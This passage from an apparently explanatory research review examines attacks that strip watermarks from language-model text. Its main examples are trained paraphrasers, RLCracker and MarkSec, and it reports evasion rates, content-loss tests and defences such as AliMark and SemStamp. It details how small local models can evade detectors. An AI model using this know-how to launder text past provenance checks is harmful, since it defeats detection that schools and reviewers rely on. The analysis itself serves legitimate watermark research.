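A negative score means fewer green tokens than chance predicts. When a single green list applies to the whole text, most of the original's words are green, so a paraphraser that avoids them may end up with more red ones. That could explain why the model trained on Exp succeeds even though it wasn't trained against a fixed list. The model trained on Unigram also used "The" less often than the untrained model did, but used other common tokens at similar rates.

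The team ran all the schemes in MarkLLM, an open research toolkit, and did not test Google's deployed system, which uses its own models, keys, settings and detector. The results are evidence about the published SynthID algorithm, but they don't measure how often paraphrased Gemini text would evade Google's detector.

The texts were also limited to 256 tokens, and watermarks are easier to evade in short texts. In *BiMark* (2025), after mild paraphrasing by DIPPER, the detector caught 50% of SynthID texts at 50 tokens, 76% at 100 and 97% at 300. Diaa and colleagues argue that their results would be similar for longer texts. That is plausible for the trained paraphrasers, since their median p-value against the green-list watermark was still about 0.4 at 500 tokens. Untrained paraphrasers leave more of the signal intact, so their evasion rates would probably fall on longer texts.

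## Does the attack preserve meaning, and can other watermarks resist it?

Diaa and colleagues report that their trained paraphrasers cause a negligible loss of text quality. Their evidence supports this if quality means how well the rewrite answers the original prompt, but they offer much less evidence that the rewrite keeps the content of the watermarked text.

### What the quality scores compare

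The main score comes from Llama3-8B, a small language model. It receives the prompt and the rewrite, and grades the rewrite out of 100 for accuracy, level of detail, spelling, grammar and word choice. It does not receive the watermarked text that was paraphrased.

The definition of robustness calls for a score Q(x, y) that compares the paraphrase with the original, but the other four metrics don't make this comparison either. In one, the judge explains its reasoning before grading. In another, it chooses between the paraphrase and an unwatermarked answer to the same prompt. MAUVE measures how closely the paraphrases, taken together, resemble unwatermarked answers, and perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text.

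On most of these measures, the trained paraphrasers do at least as well as the untrained one. On text from Llama2-13b, the untrained Llama2-7b and the best trained paraphrasers all had a median judge score of 0.92. The best paraphraser trained on the provider's own scheme raised MAUVE from 0.17 to 0.42. GPT-4o-mini, a stronger judge, gave similarly high grades to trained and untrained paraphrasers, and lower grades to texts with deleted or substituted words.

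The paraphrasers' median judge scores match to two decimal places, even though their outputs differ in perplexity and MAUVE. The judge may be too coarse to tell competent texts apart, which makes the equal medians less reassuring.

Perplexity rose from 4.74 to 6.69. Diaa and colleagues are not concerned, because a higher value only means that a language model assigned the text a lower probability. Avoiding the most likely phrases would raise perplexity, but so would overwrought prose, and some of the published samples are overwrought. For example, one trained paraphraser begins the Dr. Brainiac story with "Intergalactic luminary".

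The book report on *Don Quixote* shows how a paraphrase can lose content and still read as a good answer. In the watermarked original, Quixote mistakes windmills for giants, a puppet play for a real tale of love and betrayal, and a barber for the Grand Duchess of Lithuania. The untrained paraphraser kept all three episodes, though it turned the barber into a peasant. The trained one replaced them all with "absurd yet poignant events". Its report is still fluent, so a judge who sees only the prompt and the rewrite has little reason to lower the grade.

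One example cannot show how often this happens, but some loss is likely because the trained paraphrasers' output is slightly shorter. Diaa and colleagues used no human raters, which they considered impractical, and they acknowledge that the automatic judge is noisy and may not match human opinion.

How much the lost details matter depends on the attacker. A student who needs a book report, or a spammer who needs a plausible article, may not care which episodes the paraphrase keeps, so grading it against the prompt is roughly the right test for them. Someone disguising the source of a medical summary or a set of instructions needs the details intact. The experiments left out computer code and question answering, where one missing detail can make the text useless.

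### Tests that require the content to survive

*RLCracker*, by other researchers, tests whether a later trained attack preserves content. It reports that a 3-billion-parameter model evaded detection on 98.5% of 1,500-token texts with the Unigram watermark. The average similarity between rewrite and source was 0.92 on the P-SP scale, which has a maximum of 1, and the ICML 2026 abstract describes the shift in meaning as minimal. Unigram was the attack's best case. Against five other watermarks at the same length, the same model succeeded on 66.5% to 77.8% of texts.

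*Learning to Follow In-Context Watermark Instructions via Self-Distillation* tests RLCracker on a different type of watermark, the in-context watermark, which comes from an instruction in the model's input. Someone who does not run the model can therefore add it. ICML used a similar method in 2026 to look for peer reviews written by language models and flagged 795, about 1% of the total.

The test covers three such instructions, which tell the model to favour tokens from a given set, to favour words that begin with certain letters, or to make the first letters of its sentences spell a secret string. The attacker had 100 watermarked samples to train on. A language model then graded each rewrite from 1 to 5 for how much of the source's substance it kept. A 5 means every claim, name, number and qualification is present, a 4 means one or two minor details are missing, and a 2 means most of the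 substance is gone.

The table gives evasion rates at a false positive rate of 1%, counting only rewrites that met each content requirement. The first figure in each cell is for RLCracker and the second is for an ordinary paraphrase by a language model.

| Minimum content grade | Favoured tokens | Favoured initial letters | Secret string |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% / 55% | 98% / 37% | 99% / 39% |
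| 3 | 89% / 55% | 92% / 37% | 94% / 39% |
| 4 | 26% / 55% | 37% / 37% | 38% / 39% |
| 4.5 | 1% / 54% | 37% / 37% | 7% / 39% |

RLCracker does much better than ordinary paraphrasing when a rewrite may lose several substantive points. When the rewrite must keep nearly everything, ordinary paraphrasing does as well or better. The 37% for RLCracker in the bottom row may be an error, because it exactly equals the figure for ordinary paraphrasing, while RLCracker's results on the other two watermarks fell sharply.

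Part of the gap between the two papers comes from how similar a rewrite must be to its source to count as a success. *RLCracker* requires a similarity above 0.7. At that threshold, the attack also evaded detection on 84% to 88% of responses in the in-context test, but at 0.9 the figure was no more than 4%.

The threshold does not explain everything, because the rewrites in the in-context test were less faithful overall, with an average similarity of about 0.78. The cause is hard to isolate because the watermarks also differed and a different team trained the attack. P-SP is also a crude measure of meaning. It averages the representations of all the word pieces in a text and ignores their order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" would get the same representation.

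Li and colleagues found a similar reversal in *MarkSec*. On web text, averaged over six watermarking methods, SIRA removed about 90% of the watermarks that the detector had found, and a plain rewrite by a language model removed about 87%. When they counted only rewrites that also scored at least 3 out of 5 from an automatic judge, SIRA succeeded on 51% of all texts and the plain rewrite on 69%. The second pair of rates includes texts whose watermark was undetectable from the start, so only part of the drop reflects poor quality. The reversal is still clear, and the plain rewrite also led when the minimum score was 2 or 4.

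An attack that edits individual tokens is the most extreme case. On SynthID text from two models, it removed 186 of 191 detectable watermarks, but only 49 of those rewrites passed the quality test. The plain rewrite removed 178 of 192, and 170 passed.

Neither the in-context study nor *MarkSec* tested Diaa and colleagues' paraphrasers, so none of these results applies directly to them. They were trained differently from RLCracker and may preserve more content or less. But the results show that a paraphraser can lose much of the source text's content despite a high evasion rate and a good average score. Someone could settle the question by grading the output of their published paraphrasers against the source texts on the same scale.

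### Putting the signal in sentences or meaning

Diaa and colleagues tested no defences. They recommend that designers use trained attacks while developing a watermark, for instance through adversarial training, in which a system learns from attempts to defeat it. They suggest starting with attackers who have only the watermarked text.

The attack works by replacing tokens, so one way to resist it is to base the watermark on something a good paraphrase should preserve. SemStamp (2024) watermarks whole sentences using an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a sentence's meaning, so that a sentence and its paraphrase get similar numbers. The preceding sentence determines which region of the embedding space counts as green, and the program chooses a next sentence that falls in that region. The detector counts how many sentences fall in their green regions.

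The weakness is that each sentence's green region depends on the sentence before it. *AliMark* (Li, Qu et al., 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 changed the number of sentences in most of the 500 texts it paraphrased. If a paraphraser splits a sentence in two, the detector derives the wrong green region for the sentence that follows, even if that sentence is unchanged.

AliMark removes this dependence. The key is a long secret string of bits, and each sentence has to carry the next eight. For each sentence, the model generates 64 candidates, and the program reads eight bits from each candidate's embedding by checking which side of each of eight secret planes the embedding falls on. It then keeps the candidate whose bits best match those in the key. Often no candidate matches exactly, because eight bits have 256 possible patterns and there are only 64 candidates.

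The detector then tries to undo the paraphraser's restructuring by merging neighbouring sentences, one pair at a time, and splitting sentences at their midpoints, one at a time. It aligns the bits from every version with the secret string, allowing for missing or extra sentences, and takes the score from the best alignment.

The next table shows the share of watermarked texts that the detectors caught at a 1% false positive rate. The texts come from a 1.3-billion-parameter model prompted with opening sentences from a collection of book texts. Pegasus rewrites one sentence at a time, whereas DIPPER and GPT-3.5 rewrite whole passages. PMark is another recent sentence-level watermark.

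| Watermark | No attack | Pegasus | DIPPER | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green-list | 100% | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| SynthID | 100% | 5.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| SemStamp | 91.4% | 65.8% | 20.3% | 17.0% |
| PMark | 97.0% | 82.6% | 26.6% | 29.2% |
| AliMark | 100% | 93.8% | 55.8% | 60.2% |

The sentence-level schemes clearly resist paraphrasing better, but the token-level results are unusually poor. In *MarkSec*, DIPPER left 12% to 25% of detectable green-list watermarks in place, so the settings here may have favoured the newer designs. AliMark's detection rate also varies, and its detector caught only 36.0% of the GPT-3.5 paraphrases of web text. The scheme also takes a lot of computation because it generates many sentences for each one it keeps. With eight candidates instead of 64, detection of GPT-3.5 paraphrases of the book texts fell from 66.6% to 29.6%, at a false positive rate of 5%.

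All the paraphrasers in the *AliMark* comparison are general-purpose models that were not trained against these watermarks. Training such an attack looks feasible, because Diaa and colleagues' method needs an untrained paraphraser that sometimes succeeds, and GPT-3.5 already evades AliMark on about 40% of the book texts. A trained paraphraser might learn to merge, split and reorder sentences more aggressively, which often changes the meaning little. AliMark's detector tries only one merge or split at a time, a limit its designers acknowledge. But if the attacker has to change what individual sentences mean, evading AliMark should lose more content than evading a token-level watermark. Only a test could show which of these effects is larger.

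Basing the green list on meaning, as SIR does, has not been enough by itself to resist paraphrasing. In the test on book texts, the detector caught only 0.2% of SIR-watermarked texts paraphrased by GPT-3.5, even at a false positive rate of 5%.

An, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robust and Secure LLM Watermarking*, train the watermark itself. A small model reads a text and chooses one green list, and a language model then paraphrases the text with a preference for green tokens. The small model receives a reward when the watermark is detectable and another when it remains detectable after the text is paraphrased again.

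It also earns a reward when the watermark disappears after someone reverses the text's sentiment or inserts hate speech. If the watermark survived every edit, an attacker could add abuse to a provider's text and the detector would still attribute the result to the provider. The two goals conflict because the watermark has to survive a complete rewording but disappear when a few words change the message. A model could also earn the reward for hate speech by giving a low score to any text that contains it, watermarked or not. To prevent this, An and colleagues apply the same edits to unwatermarked texts and penalise scores that move away from neutral.

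They report a better balance of detectability, text quality, robustness and security than earlier schemes, with the clearest gain in resistance to malicious edits. Their method is close to the adversarial training that Diaa and colleagues recommend, except that the small model adapts to the paraphrases but no paraphraser is trained against the small model. A watermark trained this way could therefore resist the kinds of rewriting it was trained on and still fail against an attacker who trains a paraphraser on the finished scheme.

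### What training adds to a capable paraphraser

General-purpose models can remove many watermarks without special training. *RLCracker* compares models of different sizes on 1,500-token texts, using only a simple request to paraphrase. Against the green-list watermark, the evasion rate rose from 6% for a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to 47% for the 8-billion-parameter version and 49% for GPT-4o. Against SynthID, the rates for the same three models were 39%, 78% and 88%. These rates include only rewrites with a similarity above 0.7.

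Training helps most where ordinary paraphrasing fails. On long Unigram texts, GPT-4o succeeded 6.75% of the time, compared with 98.5% for the trained 3-billion-parameter model. On 500-token texts with a variant of the green-list watermark, GPT-4o succeeded 87% of the time and the trained model 90%. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and today's leading models are much more capable, so the advantage of training has probably shrunk.

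A small trained model still has practical advantages. Diaa and colleagues point out that a company hosting a large model can charge for every token, refuse the request or watermark the paraphrase. An attacker avoids all three problems by running a small model on their own computer. Avoiding the new watermark matters more as providers adopt watermarking, because someone who uses another company's chatbot to remove a watermark from an essay may end up with that company's watermark in the text.

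### The impossibility theorem

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang et al., 2024) shows that, under certain conditions, no watermark design can be robust against every attacker. According to Diaa and colleagues' summary, the result assumes that the attacker has two tools, called oracles. The attacker uses a quality oracle to check whether a text is still good. A perturbation oracle randomly changes the text, with a reasonable chance of keeping it good.

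The attacker changes the text, keeps the new version if its quality does not drop, and repeats. This is a random walk through the space of good texts. If the changes can reach most of that space in a feasible number of steps, the final text depends very little on where the walk began. A detector with a low false positive rate can flag only a small share of unwatermarked texts, so the walk will probably end at a text the detector does not flag. The argument does not depend on how the watermark works, so it applies to watermarks in meaning as well as in tokens.

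In practice, this procedure can be a poor way to remove a watermark. The random-walk attack that Li and colleagues adapted for *MarkSec* removed about 79% of detectable watermarks on the web text, but only 36% of all texts both lost the watermark and passed the quality test, roughly half the rate of a plain rewrite. The theorem assumes ideal tools, while the attack used an imperfect judge and a limited number of steps.

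Diaa and colleagues showed by experiment that particular watermarks fail against an attack that needs little compute and rewrites a text in a single pass. This does not follow from the theorem, which does not guarantee that an attack will take little effort. The experiments also do not rule out a better watermark that could resist such an attack.

Watermarks may also still be useful where the theorem's assumptions fail. An attacker who cannot tell a sound legal argument from a flawed one has no reliable quality oracle. And if a rewrite must keep every fact in the original, rather than just answer the prompt, far fewer rewrites are acceptable, so a random walk may not get far enough from the watermarked text to remove the watermark.
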